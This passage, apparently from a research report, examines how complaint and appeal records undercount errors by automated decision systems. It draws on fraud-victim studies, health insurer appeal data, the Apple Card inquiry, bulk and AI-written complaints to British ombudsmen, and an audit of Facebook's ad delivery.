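Public bodies may not pool the complaints they receive. De Troya and colleagues think the Dutch city that uses the welfare program Avola might not, although they did not observe this. If it doesn't, the developer would never be asked to correct a recurring error. The study, published in August 2026, drew on interviews and workshops with eight people from the city, the municipal ombudsman's office and civil society groups, and on the city's *algorithm register*, a public list of the algorithms it uses. A participant from a civil society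 group couldn't tell from the register how the city handled complaints in practice.

A city is well placed to do better, because it should have a file on everyone who applied for benefits and could calculate each group's share from its own records. If Avola applied a rule wrongly to self-employed people, for example, they might make up a far larger share of complainants than of applicants. However, a single city may receive too few complaints about one program to trigger a flag. Cities that use the same program could pool their complaints, as long as they had set it up with the same rules.

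### Estimating what goes unreported

*Graph-Based Prediction Models for Data Debiasing* (2025) explains that correcting a count of reports requires other information, because the reporting rate can't be determined from the count alone. Most recent methods for correcting counts come from research on problems that residents report to their city, such as potholes and fallen trees.

Liu, Bhandaram and Garg measured how quickly further reports arrive after the first report of an incident, as *Scaling the Queue* (2026) explains. The first report shows that the incident is real, so a long wait for the second suggests that people in that area are slow to report and that other incidents there may have gone unreported. The method suits incidents that many people can see, such as a fallen tree. A refused loan normally affects one person, who has no reason to report it twice, so among AI errors the method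 would work better for public failures, such as a chatbot that gives everyone the same wrong answer.

*Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) describes a correction for flood reports in New York that uses an Ising model, which assumes that neighbouring places tend to be in the same state. If no flood is reported in a district but floods are reported in all the districts around it, that district has probably flooded too. Wrong decisions don't spread between neighbouring places as floods do, but an analyst could treat people with similar applications as neighbours. She would have to assume that the system makes similar mistakes about them.

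A third approach, and the most promising for automated decisions, combines reports with independent inspections. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) uses 9.6 million reports from New York residents and about a million ratings by city inspectors. It excludes inspections triggered by a report, because they provide no information about places where people don't report problems. The reports cover 139 types of problem but the ratings cover only five, so for most types, corrections must rely on what those five show about reporting.

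A lender could do something similar by rechecking a random sample of refusals from each group. In the earlier example, it would find that the minority's error rate was twice the average and that its members complained half as often per error. It would then know the relative risk without needing any complaints. But checking 500 refusals in each of 115 groups would mean reading 57,500 files, which few lenders would do every month. They could instead check a few large groups occasionally and use the results, rather than a guess, to set *b* when testing the complaints that arrive between checks. They would have to check again whenever people's willingness to complain changed, for example after a newspaper story or a clearer refusal letter.

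## Who complains and who stays silent in complaint and appeal records

A complaint database records only people who complained, so it can't show whether people in a poor district send few complaints because they have little to complain about or because they have given up on complaining. The strongest studies therefore start from a list of victims compiled for another purpose and compare it with the complaints.

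### Nine frauds with known victims

Devesh Raval, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer protection agency, found such lists in law enforcement cases. *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace* (Raval 2018) uses fraudulent companies' own customer data from nine cases to compare each company's customers with the people who complained about it to Consumer Sentinel, a database of complaints from government agencies and the Better Business Bureaus, which are private bodies. Dividing complaints by victims gives the report-to-incidence ratio, which Dai and her co-authors could only make assumptions about.

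The ratio of complaints to victims was usually tiny but varied enormously. In the largest case, a company that Raval is not allowed to name cheated over 12 million people out of roughly $40 to $90 each and drew 4,271 complaints, or one for every 2,900 victims. MoneyNow, which sold a bogus business opportunity, took about $2,800 each from 1,801 people and drew 259 complaints, or one for every seven victims. Many more victims may have complained to the companies, since surveys find that people do this far more often than they complain to the authorities.

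Raval had the victims' addresses but not their race, so he compared postal areas. After adjusting for income, education, age and other differences, he estimated that complaints per victim fall by 61% as an area's share of Black residents rises from 0% to 100%, and by 43% for the same rise in the share of Hispanic residents. The estimate for Black residents was negative in all nine cases and statistically significant in six, while the estimate for Hispanic residents was negative in seven and significant in five. Income mattered less, with complaints per victim 31% higher in areas with twice the median income. Because these figures describe areas, they can't show which residents stayed silent.

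### Ignorance or mistrust

Victims who stayed silent may not have known that a company had cheated them, or where to complain. Raval reasoned that this should matter less when people lose thousands of dollars, because they will notice the loss and have good reason to find the right office. But in Black areas, the shortfall in complaints grew from 52% in cases with small losses to 80% in cases with large ones. In Hispanic areas it shrank from 76% to 47%, so not knowing may explain part of the silence there.

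The test also assumes that people who lose a lot of money know that somebody cheated them. All three cases with big losses involved business opportunities or business coaching. Raval (2019), in *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers*, points out that victims of pyramid schemes may blame their own lack of ability. A failed entrepreneur could make the same mistake and see no reason to complain.

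Mistrust of government may not be why victims in heavily minority areas complain less. In the General Social Survey, a national survey of American attitudes, Black and Hispanic respondents were about as likely as white respondents to trust people in government, or slightly more so. Victims in heavily minority areas were also less likely to complain to the Better Business Bureaus, which aren't part of the government. The survey groups differed much more in their trust of people generally. 39% of white respondents said that most people can be trusted, compared with 16% of Black and 17% of Hispanic respondents.

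Raval therefore favours trust in society as the explanation. Complaining takes time and mostly helps other people, so somebody who feels shut out of society has little reason to do it. He reached this conclusion largely by ruling out alternatives and did not measure any individual victim's trust, and he describes the evidence as limited. If he is right, advertising the complaint form may bring in more complaints without closing the gap. He recommends that agencies work with local organisations to convince residents that their complaints are wanted and would help their own communities.

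### More complaints per person, fewer per victim

Raval's 2019 paper covers 7.1 million complaints to Consumer Sentinel between 2014 and 2018. It finds that 43% more complaints per person come from an all-Black area than from an otherwise similar area with no Black residents. This seems at first to contradict the findings above.

Both results can be true, because one counts complaints per resident and the other counts complaints per victim. Ideal, a company in one of the nine fraud cases, bought the details of people who had applied for payday loans and charged them without providing any service. In mostly Black areas, the number of Ideal victims per resident was 2.62 times the national average, and the number of complaints per resident was 1.82 times the average. Complaints per victim were therefore about 30% below the national average (1.82 / 2.62 = 0.69). A regulator relying only on complaints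 would have seen that Ideal hit Black areas harder, but would have badly underestimated the difference.

Raval proposes weighting complaints to correct for this. For each area, he uses the nine cases to predict the number of victims per complaint, and multiplies the area's complaints by that number. He scales the weights so that the median area has a weight of 1. The median weight for mostly Black areas is 1.97, so a complaint from a typical mostly Black area counts almost twice as much as one from the median area overall.

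The correction greatly changes the 2019 paper's fraud figures. All-Black areas sent only 7% more complaints per person than areas with no Black residents, but their estimated rate of victimisation was 161% higher. All-Hispanic areas sent 47% fewer complaints per person, but their estimated rate was 6% higher. Raval says to take these estimates "with a grain of salt" because they use nine cases to represent every kind of fraud. They are an even worse guide to wrongly refused loans or benefits, which would need new weights calculated from people known to have received a wrong decision. Weighting also can't recover a problem that nobody in an area reports.

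Lists of victims are rare, but Liu, Bhandaram and Garg found large differences, without using one, in how quickly neighbourhoods in New York and Chicago report problems such as fallen trees. Their method relies on timing repeat reports of the same problem, so it is of little use for refusal letters.

### Who uses the financial regulator's database

Who complains depends partly on where complaints go. The table shows Raval's estimates of how much complaint rates in certain areas differ from those in similar areas with no Black residents, no Hispanic residents or no graduates.

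| Complaints to | All-Black area | All-Hispanic area | Area with 60% graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any organisation in Consumer Sentinel | +43% | −37% | +38% |
| Federal Trade Commission | +14% | −27% | +33% |
| Better Business Bureaus | +63% | −45% | +49% |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | +273% | +29% | +135% |

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) deals almost entirely with finance, but this explains only part of the difference. When Raval looked at financial complaints alone, all-Black areas still complained 276% more to the CFPB, 146% more to the Better Business Bureaus, and 100% more to the FTC. Highly educated areas complained far more than others to the CFPB, but no more than others to the Better Business Bureaus or the FTC. Two agencies that take complaints about the same industry can therefore get very different impressions of who has problems with it.

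To complain to the Bureau, a customer picks a type of product, describes the problem and names the company. The Bureau then tries to get a response from the company within 15 days. In *The Financial Restitution Gap in Consumer Finance*, Haendler and Heimer examined the complaints filed between January 2014 and March 2020. In about 80% of them, the company closed the matter with an explanation. Only about 5% brought the customer any money.

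Customers in poorer areas and in areas with more Black residents were about 30% less likely to get money. Of the fifth of complaints from the poorest areas, 4.2% led to a payment, compared with 6.3% of the fifth from the richest. For the areas with the most and the fewest Black residents, the figures were 4.0% and 5.9%. Haendler and Heimer found no large differences in how readable the complaints were, and they don't think differences in the products can explain the gap. They also found that the gap hardly existed under President Obama and grew under President Trump. Payments began to fall around the time of Trump's election, before he replaced the Bureau's director.

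One possible explanation, offered without direct evidence, is that companies expected a more lenient regulator and became less generous, especially to customers who brought in less revenue. If it is right, a payment depends on the company's incentives as well as on the merits of the complaint, and the share of complaints that end in a payment would be a poor measure of how many are justified.

Haendler and Heimer also report that rich and poor areas file equal shares of the complaints, which is hard to reconcile with Raval's figures. The equal shares may be an artefact of how they grouped the data. They describe sorting the complaints into five groups by area income, and if they made the groups equal in size, each would contain a fifth of the complaints no matter who complained. They also used county averages for income and race, while Raval used smaller areas and adjusted for other differences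 between those areas. Raval's study is the better guide to who complains, though theirs is more useful on what happens after a complaint is filed.

Complaints can lead to refunds, and law enforcement agencies can also use them. The Bureau contributed about a million of the complaints in Raval's data to Consumer Sentinel, a database for those agencies. Some of the complaints in his fraud study came from sets that the authorities had used in their cases.

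Enforcement can also produce complaints. Haendler and Heimer studied the Bureau's cases against Navient, a student loan company that it sued in 2017, and Wells Fargo, a bank that had signed customers up for fraudulent accounts. Complaints about both companies rose, and by similar amounts in richer and poorer areas. The publicity probably prompted people to complain.

### Four million refusals by health insurers

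Appeal records have an advantage over complaint databases because the organisation usually knows how many decisions people could have appealed. Some of the best figures come from American health insurers, which often require *prior authorization*, meaning that a doctor must get the insurer's approval before giving a treatment. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers cover about 33 million people under Medicare, the public programme mainly for older Americans. These insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed refusals.

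Patients and doctors choose which refusals to appeal, and they probably choose the ones they expect to win, so the high success rate of appeals doesn't show that about four in five of all refusals were wrong. They appealed 11.5% of refusals and won 80.7% of those appeals, so successful appeals make up 9% of all refusals. The share of all refusals that insurers would overturn on appeal could be anywhere from 9%, if they would have upheld every refusal that nobody appealed, to 98%, if they would have overturned all of them. A successful appeal also doesn't always reveal an error, because, as KFF notes, the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later.

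Reviewing a random sample of decisions can narrow this range. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, examined a random sample of 250 prior authorization refusals that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Experts on Medicare's rules reviewed the files, with help from doctors when a case depended on medical need. They estimated that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules and should probably have been approved. By contrast, insurers overturned about 75% of the refusals that people appealed between 2014 and 2016.

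This estimate assumes that 13% of refusals were still wrong in 2024. If every successful appeal exposed a real error, about 4% of the refusals that nobody appealed were wrong. If none did, because the doctors had all sent in missing documents, the share could be as high as 15%. Both figures are far below 80.7%, but even 4% would mean about 150,000 wrong refusals that nobody challenged. The true share may have changed since 2019, partly because a 2023 federal rule restricted the grounds on which insurers can refuse.

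The watchdog's reviewers also found faults that can recur across cases. One insurer refused a walking frame to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare has no such restriction, so the insurer could have wrongly refused many other patients under the same rule. Another insurer's software picked the wrong tax number for a physical therapist and rejected the bill. The insurer discovered this only when the watchdog asked for the file, and reported that the fault might have affected 163 other payment requests.

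Since 2026, insurers in several markets have had to publish their overturn rates. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives the following averages for large insurers in 2025. Medicaid is the public programme for people on low incomes, and the Marketplace sells private insurance to individuals.

| Market | Requests refused | Appealed refusals overturned | Lowest and highest insurer |
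|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% | 40% to over 90% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% | 22% to 81% |
| Marketplace | 18% | 43% | 16% to 54% |

KFF used different insurers and averaged them differently than in the previous year, so the drop from 80.7% to 67% doesn't show that the overturn rate fell. The differences between markets are also hard to interpret. When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which does not happen in the other two markets. The health department's watchdog has suggested that this makes Medicare Advantage insurers review appeals more carefully. A high overturn rate could therefore reflect careful reviews rather than bad first decisions.

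Insurers don't have to publish the number of appeals, the treatments involved or the reasons for each outcome, so an insurer that reports an overturn rate of 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

The share of refusals that people appeal doesn't reliably predict how many of those appeals they win, so appeal results can't be used to estimate how many unappealed refusals were wrong. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, people appealed only 1.5% of refusals for medical equipment in 2022 but won 64% of those appeals. They appealed almost 20% of refusals for ambulance transport and won 26%. These figures suggest that people have stronger cases when few appeal, but the 2024 figures for Medicare Advantage insurers don't fit that pattern. Kaiser had both the lowest share of refusals appealed (1.6%) and the lowest overturn rate (51%).

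### Naming, blaming and claiming after a refusal

Felstiner and colleagues' three stages help show where these patients fall silent. The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* reports a 2025 survey of 4,589 privately insured adults under 65. About one in five said an insurer had refused in the past year to cover care a doctor recommended for them or a family member. These people had noticed a problem (naming), and nearly nine in ten held the insurer responsible (blaming), but only about half challenged the decision (claiming). The survey couldn't count people who never learned of a refusal, for example because their doctor ordered something else without telling them.

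The survey's figure of half is far higher than the 11.5% in the Medicare Advantage records. In the Marketplace, people appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims, according to a KFF analysis cited in the Center for Health Journalism's *Q&A*. These sources cover different people and measure different things. Survey respondents reported refusals they remembered, and some may have counted an angry phone call as a challenge. The records give formal appeals as a share of all refusals, including minor ones the patient may never have seen. The low appeal rates therefore don't show that most patients who know about a refusal accept it.

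Many people who didn't appeal told the Commonwealth Fund's interviewers that appealing would make no difference. Others doubted they had the right to appeal or didn't know whom to contact. In KFF's *Consumer Survey Highlights Problems with Denied Health Insurance Claims*, 69% of people with a denied claim didn't know whether they could appeal, and 86% didn't know which government agency to call for help. *Rationing by Inconvenience* (2024), based on a survey of 1,340 adults and 110 interviews, found that people who underestimated how often appeals succeed were less likely to appeal.

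Information therefore seems to matter more here than it did among Raval's fraud victims. Printing an insurer's overturn rate on each refusal letter might persuade some patients to appeal. But the survey shows only a correlation, and pessimistic patients may have had other reasons not to appeal.

People with lower incomes are also less likely to appeal. Someone who earns $25,000 a year is nine percentage points less likely to appeal than someone who earns $100,000, according to the Scholars Strategy Network. The Health Policy Institute of Ohio (2025) describes a study of insurance claims in which patients with household incomes below $50,000 were the least likely to have a refusal contested or reversed. Successful appeals therefore underrepresent poorer patients. *Rationing by Inconvenience* reports that patients in worse health were also less likely to win. If a faulty program wrongly refused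 poor and very sick patients more often than others, an analyst who studied only successful appeals could easily miss the pattern.

### No separate figures for AI

None of these figures separates refusals by an AI system from refusals by a person, although KFF reports that insurers use AI to review requests. A bill before Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act of 2025, would make Medicare Advantage insurers report how many requests they approved or refused with technology such as AI. To learn who contests automated refusals, researchers would also need data on which of those refusals people appealed and on the patients involved.

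Another source may be a trial that traditional Medicare began in six states on 1 January 2026. It uses technology such as AI to review requests for treatments such as skin substitutes and pain procedures. If officials publish the appeals, the records could provide some of the first figures on how often patients and doctors challenge AI-assisted refusals. But the trial introduced new approval requirements, so there may be few earlier refusals by human reviewers for comparison. Some experiments have found that people feel less outrage at an algorithm's decision than at a person's. This might make them less likely to appeal, but the insurance figures can't yet show whether it does.

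## Mistaken, strategic and AI-written complaints

People also complain about decisions that were right. Some are mistaken, and others want an advantage whatever the merits of their case. These complaints take up time and make valid ones harder to find.

### Why a more accurate system gets worse complaints

In this invented example, a system makes 10,000 decisions. Complaints come from 20% of the people it wrongs and 3% of the people it treats correctly.

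| Decisions that are wrong | Valid complaints | Invalid complaints | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 270 | 43% |
| 1% | 20 | 297 | 6% |

If *e* is the share of decisions that are wrong, *w* the share of wronged people who complain and *r* the share of correctly treated people who complain, then

share valid = *ew* / (*ew* + (1 − *e*)*r*).

The second system makes a tenth as many errors, but the number of complaints falls only from 470 to 317, because most complaints come from the 9,900 people it treated correctly. The valid share would stay at 43% only if those people complained one-eleventh as often.

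A reviewer who spends an hour on each complaint finds a valid one every two or three hours with the first system and every 16 hours with the second. If she rejected every complaint about the second system unread, she would be right 94% of the time, but she would miss all 20 valid complaints, which may share a single cause. A low overturn rate can therefore mean that the system is accurate, that reviewers have stopped checking complaints, or both.

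Invalid complaints also dilute the patterns that statistical tests look for. Suppose 5% of applicants hold a housing voucher, and 15 of the 20 valid complaints come from voucher holders. Among valid complaints alone, voucher holders appear at 15 times their expected share. If the 297 invalid complaints come from all applicants equally, about 15 of those are also from voucher holders, who then make up 30 of the 317 total complaints, less than twice their expected share. Voucher holders are still overrepresented, but it takes far more reports to confirm this.

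The example holds *w* and *r* fixed. In practice, developers probably fix the obvious errors first, so the people who are still wronged may be less likely to notice the error. If people couldn't tell a wrong decision from a right one at all, *w* would equal *r*, and the complaints would contain the same share of errors as a random sample of decisions.

### The Apple Card complaints

In November 2019, David Heinemeier Hansson, a software developer, wrote on Twitter that Apple Card had given him 20 times the credit limit it gave his wife, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the higher credit score. He called the card's algorithm sexist. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, replied that his limit was 10 times his wife's. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, denied discriminating, and New York's financial regulator opened an investigation.

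Sixteen months later, the regulator's *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (New York State Department of Financial Services, 2021) analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and found no unlawful discrimination, either deliberate or through a neutral rule that put women at a disadvantage. The bank could give lawful reasons for the decisions people had complained about, such as income, debt and credit history. Some couples had assumed that sharing their finances entitled them to the same credit limit, but lenders may assess each applicant separately. A wife who uses a card on her husband's account doesn't build up the same credit history as he does.

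The complaints were therefore mistaken about unlawful sex bias. Two people comparing their credit limits can't tell whether the lender treats women worse than men with similar finances. The regulator needed data on hundreds of thousands of applicants to find out.

The complaints were right about poor customer service and transparency. Hansson had also objected that nobody at Apple could explain the difference and that staff simply blamed the algorithm. The regulator found faults in both areas, which it said the companies had since taken steps to fix. By the definition used here, a complaint about how a company handled a decision is valid if the handling was bad, even if the decision was lawful. A reviewer who had filed Hansson's complaint under "sex bias, unfounded" would have lost the valid part of it.

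The complaints may also have pointed to a weakness in credit scoring generally. A woman with a short credit history of her own and a share in a rich household may be a safer borrower than her credit file suggests. The regulator's superintendent, Linda Lacewell, described the inquiry as a reminder that unequal access to credit persists. But a lender can pass the fair lending test by treating similar files alike, even if the files describe people poorly.

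Hansson said his wife's limit went up as soon as the story became a public relations problem. Customers without his large following had a harder time. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that Apple had failed to pass tens of thousands of disputed Apple Card transactions on to Goldman Sachs.

### Complaints as a weapon or a business

Under US copyright law, complaints can trigger action almost automatically. A website that promptly removes material after a copyright owner complains is protected from liability for it, so removing the material is safer than checking the complaint first. *Efficient Process or "Chilling Effects"?* (Urban and Quilter, 2006) found that 57% of the notices asking Google to remove links from its search index came from businesses targeting apparent competitors. This is stronger evidence of a motive for abuse than of abuse itself, because a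 competitor can have a genuine copyright claim.

*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) studied a sample drawn from 108 million removal requests. About 4% named material that didn't match the copyrighted work at all, which would mean over four million such requests in the full set. Roughly another 28% raised some other doubt about their validity. Software had generated most of the requests, so many of the faults were probably unintended matching errors.

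Social media users can attack an opponent in a similar way, by filing many reports against his account. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* for the first quarter of 2022 describes about 200 accounts run from Russia that falsely reported people, mostly in Ukraine and Russia, for offences such as hate speech. The accounts' operators sent hundreds and sometimes thousands of reports against a target, and coordinated in a group that was ostensibly about cooking. A moderator who judged harm by the number of reports would have punished the victims. The report covers networks that Meta caught, so it shows that the tactic exists but not how common it is.

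Mass complaints about credit reports are harder to judge. American credit repair firms charge people to dispute negative entries in their credit files, and some dispute accurate entries too. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau received about 3.2 million complaints in 2024, nearly twice as many as in 2023, and about 85% of them concerned credit reporting. The three big credit bureaus, which compile the files, blame credit repair firms for much of the volume.

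The credit bureaus' own behaviour makes the claim difficult to check. In its *Annual Report of Credit and Consumer Reporting Complaints* (2022), the regulator found that the three bureaus reported giving relief in nearly 25% of the complaints it examined from 2019, but in less than 2% of those from 2021. They often gave no substantive response when they suspected that a third party had sent the complaint, so the fall doesn't show that valid complaints had become rare. Real errors are common. In a 2012 Federal Trade Commission study, 1,001 consumers reviewed their credit reports with expert help, and about one in five got a correction after disputing an entry.

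Britain has tried charging firms that file complaints in bulk. The Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, at no charge to consumers. Since April 2025, professional representatives such as claims management companies have had to pay £250 for each case beyond their first ten in a year, according to City AM's *Banks ombudsman complaints slump after Treasury overhaul*. After the fee began, the number of cases they filed fell from about 37,100 between July and September 2024 to 4,300 in the same months of 2025, according to IFA Magazine's *Financial Ombudsman Service continues to see a fall in cases*.

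Regulators had also paused complaints about car loan commissions, but this can't explain most of the drop. Those complaints fell by about 7,300 from all sources, while representatives filed 32,800 fewer cases. The rest of the drop probably included many weak cases. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service, clients or their representatives withdrew or abandoned more than a third of represented complaints in 2024/25, compared with 19% in the first nine months of the charge.

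Some valid complaints probably disappeared too. Complaints that people brought themselves rose by only about 5,400, so most of the missing cases were not brought that way instead. The ombudsman continued to uphold about a third of all complaints. That share should have risen if the charge had removed only hopeless cases, although many of the cases decided that autumn would have arrived before the charge began.

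### What is known about complaints written with AI

Chatbots offer individuals some of the services that claims firms sell, at almost no cost. Since 2025, British complaint bodies have reported many more submissions that appear to be written by chatbots. Their evidence covers the number, length and validity of complaints, and is strongest on length.

In its February response to a review of AI in retail finance, the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) estimated from a small early sample that AI had probably contributed to up to 35% of replies to its initial assessments. An initial assessment is the first view an investigator gives on a case, so these replies are sent in the middle of a case, although Which?, a consumer group, later described them as complaints. People who have just learnt that they may lose have a particular reason to ask a chatbot for arguments, so the share of original complaints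 written with AI could be quite different.

Some of the replies were clear and well organised. Others cited laws and past decisions that did not exist, and staff had to check them. The longest came from professionals, who sent about 200 pages in answer to a provisional decision of six to eight pages. In March, the ombudsman's chief operating officer still called this an emerging risk and "not yet a major operational issue" for the sector (Harris, 2026, *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints*).

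By December the ombudsman was more worried about the number of complaints. It had planned for 199,000 new complaints in 2026/27, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Plans and Budget 2026/27*, and now expects 228,600. Professional Adviser's *FOS expects 273,100 complaints in 2027/28* (2026) reports that it expects a further 19% rise the following year. In LBC's *Cost of living and AI behind rising complaints, says financial ombudsman*, the ombudsman blames several factors, including the cost of living and consumers' use of AI, but doesn't say how much each contributes. The increase runs across products and types of complaint, which is as consistent with household money troubles as with a general cause such as AI. Both forecasts are below the 305,726 cases of 2024/25, when claims firms could still file for free.

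Other bodies have seen similar rises. For *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum obtained monthly figures from a dozen British complaint bodies and found a recent surge at the main ones, but he notes that direct research on the cause is limited. Legal Futures' *Legal Ombudsman receives record number of complaints* reports sharp increases at three bodies that handle complaints about lawyers, none of which could identify the cause.

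One of the three, the Legal Ombudsman for England and Wales, then commissioned the most detailed research so far. The results appeared in October (Rose, 2026, in *LeO*). In a survey of 2,196 adults, 22% had made or considered a formal complaint about a regulated service in the past year, and 54% of those had used an AI tool to help. Among people who used AI to help decide whether to complain, 47% said it swayed them against complaining and 32% said it swayed them towards it.

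In the ombudsman's survey, more people came away from chatbots discouraged from complaining than encouraged. New Law Journal's *JUSTICE research finds AI chatbot chaos* (2026) describes a study by the legal charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, which warns that a chatbot's friendly, validating tone can reinforce false beliefs, and that may well happen in some conversations. The survey figures rest on at most about 260 people's accounts of their own motives, however, and the ombudsman doesn't know what advice they received. If the chatbots talked people out of hopeless complaints, the remaining ones will be better on average, but if they talked people out of justified complaints, organisations had no chance to record those errors.

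The ombudsman also reviewed 200 complaint files and found signs of AI in 51%. The signs included heavy use of bold text, legal references that nobody could substantiate and no clear request. These are mostly signs of AI used badly. The review would miss someone who used a chatbot to translate a short, accurate letter, and it might count someone who likes bold text as an AI user. It found a "possible relationship" between heavier use of AI and more harm to the handling of a complaint, but this method of detecting AI would tend to produce one.

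None of this research compares how often complaints written with and without AI turn out to be valid. The Legal Ombudsman received 14,259 new complaints in 2025/26, 37% more than the year before, but the increase alone can't show whether the additional complaints were justified.

The length of complaints may matter more than their number, as the invented example shows. Suppose AI doubles the rate at which both wronged and correctly treated people complain about the system that errs 1% of the time. The office now gets 634 complaints, of which 40 are valid, still 6%. If it has time to read only 317, chosen at random, it will find about 20 valid ones, as it did before. If each complaint also takes twice as long to read, the office will read half as many and find about ten valid ones.

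### People who could not complain before

There is a good case for welcoming AI-written complaints. Most wronged people say nothing, often because they don't know how to complain or can't put their case in writing. Both ombudsmen report that AI helps people with language barriers and neurodivergent people. In the Legal Ombudsman's survey, three-quarters of those who used AI agreed that it helped them understand the process and feel more confident about complaining. An honest complaint that cites an invented law can still describe a real error. National Law Review's *Managing AI Complaints*, written for organisations that receive complaints, accepts that using AI doesn't mean a complaint lacks merit.

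But the people who use AI to complain are often not the ones who previously stayed silent. Among those who made or considered a complaint, 70% of under-35s used AI, compared with 16% of over-55s. People with more education and income were also more likely to use it when seeking redress. AI may therefore bring in many new complaints while making the complainants less representative of the people harmed. An analyst who compares age groups' shares of complaints could mistake young people's greater use of chatbots for a fault that affects the young.

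The general rise in complaints has not yet brought more complaints about AI systems. The Financial Ombudsman Service said in February that it received very few complaints about firms' use of AI, although a survey by two regulators found that about three-quarters of financial firms were using it. The systems may rarely err, or customers may not know that a system was involved.

### Which valid complaints each filter removes

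Organisations that can't read everything have to filter, and each filter loses a different set of valid complaints.

Fees deter small claims more reliably than weak ones. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service, a professional representative pays £260 in 2026/27 for each case the ombudsman decides in the firm's favour. Representatives take up to 30% of any award. One that wins a third of its cases loses two for each win, so each win must cover £520 in fees. At 30%, that requires an average award of about £1,730, before any other costs. A fault that takes £100 from each of 50,000 customers would not attract such a representative, however clear the evidence. The customers can still complain themselves for free, but few will over £100. Charging individuals would be worse, because the poorest would drop out first.

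**Registration stages** check that a complaint is complete and within the organisation's remit before an investigator sees it. The Financial Ombudsman Service will introduce one in 2027, and since October 2026 it has had new powers to dismiss cases that belong elsewhere. A registration stage saves a lot of work, but people who struggle with paperwork are the most likely to fail it. Complaints outside the remit can also reveal errors. For example, the ombudsman can't act on bad financial advice from an unregulated chatbot, but if it recorded the complaints it turned away, somebody could still notice that one chatbot kept giving the same bad advice.

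TechRadar's *‘Everyone’s got a free lawyer’* lists word limits and template forms among the options under discussion. Both directly limit the length of complaints. Template forms suit faults that their designer expected. An applicant whose problem fits none of the boxes will tick the nearest one or give up, and the organisation loses the reports of unforeseen failures that make complaints worth collecting. A short form with one open question would probably lose fewer of these reports.

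Rejecting complaints because they look AI-written is the worst option. Shakespeare Martineau's *AI-Generated Complaints* (2026), a law firm's advice to universities, warns that detection tools are unreliable and may be unfair to multilingual, disabled and neurodivergent people. They are among the people AI helps most.

**Deduplication**, which merges repeated complaints, is essential against the coordinated reports that Meta described, but merging complaints based on similar wording is dangerous. Five hundred letters from one template may come from 500 people with the same genuine problem, and a systematic error should produce similar letters. The credit bureaus' treatment of suspected third-party complaints carries this risk. AI makes wording an even poorer guide, since one person can use it to generate 500 different letters, while many people using the same chatbot can get nearly identical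 ones. It is safer to merge only complaints from the same person about the same decision.

**Random sampling** is the only one of these filters that doesn't favour any kind of complainant. An office that reads 100 of its 317 complaints in full will see roughly the same mix as in the whole pile, but it will often miss rare faults. If three of the 317 people suffered from the same unusual error, the chance that the sample includes at least two of them, so that a reader could see a pattern, is only about 24%. Sampling also does nothing for the people whose complaints stay unread, and the Legal Ombudsman's *Data subject access requests, complex complaints and AI* tells law firms that there is no substitute for reading what a client has sent. An organisation that owes everyone an answer can't use sampling to decide whose complaint to consider, but it can give every complaint a shorter review and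 then use sampling to choose which ones to investigate deeply for an underlying cause.

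## Audits and experiments on harms that affected people do not notice

Filters only deal with complaints that people make, and even people who are willing to complain can't report a harm they don't notice. A person may never learn that there was a decision, for example when a website doesn't show her a job advertisement. She may know her score or the price she was offered, but not what other people got. Or she may know about the decision but not see the legal or technical fault in it.

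### Job advertisements that some people never see

An employer who advertises on Facebook chooses a budget and an audience, and Facebook decides which members of that audience see the ad. Whenever a user's screen has space for an ad, Facebook runs an auction among the advertisers whose audience includes her. The highest bid doesn't always win, because Facebook also considers how relevant it expects each ad to be to her.

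In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested whether this delivery process favours some groups. They spent over $8,500 running hundreds of their own ads, chose identical audiences for ads with different content, and measured who saw each ad. Facebook doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers had to develop a way to estimate it. The table shows their most extreme results for job ads.

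| Job advertised | People who saw the ad |
|---|---|
| Lumber industry | 90% men, 72% white |
| Supermarket cashier | 85% women |
| Taxi company | 75% Black |

If women had made up half the targeted audience, a man would have been nine times as likely as a woman to see the lumber ads. Black users made up over 72% of the people who saw some housing ads and about 51% of those who saw others.

The researchers found two causes, the budget and the content of the ad, especially its picture. When they ran identical ads with different budgets, the audience was over 55% men for the cheapest campaigns and under 45% for the most expensive, apparently because advertisers compete harder for women and those with small budgets lose the auctions. To test whether users' reactions explained the effect of the content, the researchers made some pictures more than 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white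 square but software could still read the image. Facebook delivered these ads to different audiences depending on the hidden picture. Users can't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software had probably classified the ads itself.

A woman who would have liked a lumber job had no way to notice that she hadn't been shown the ad. She got no refusal, and another ad filled the space. Even if her brother mentioned seeing the ad, one comparison would prove nothing, since any two users see different ads. The employer was also unlikely to notice, because it had chosen an audience of both sexes. The auditors could see the pattern because they had placed the ads themselves and could change one thing at a time.

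When the US housing department sued Facebook over discriminatory advertising, the company replied that the department had "no evidence" that ad delivery played a part. A lack of complaints would not have contradicted this claim.

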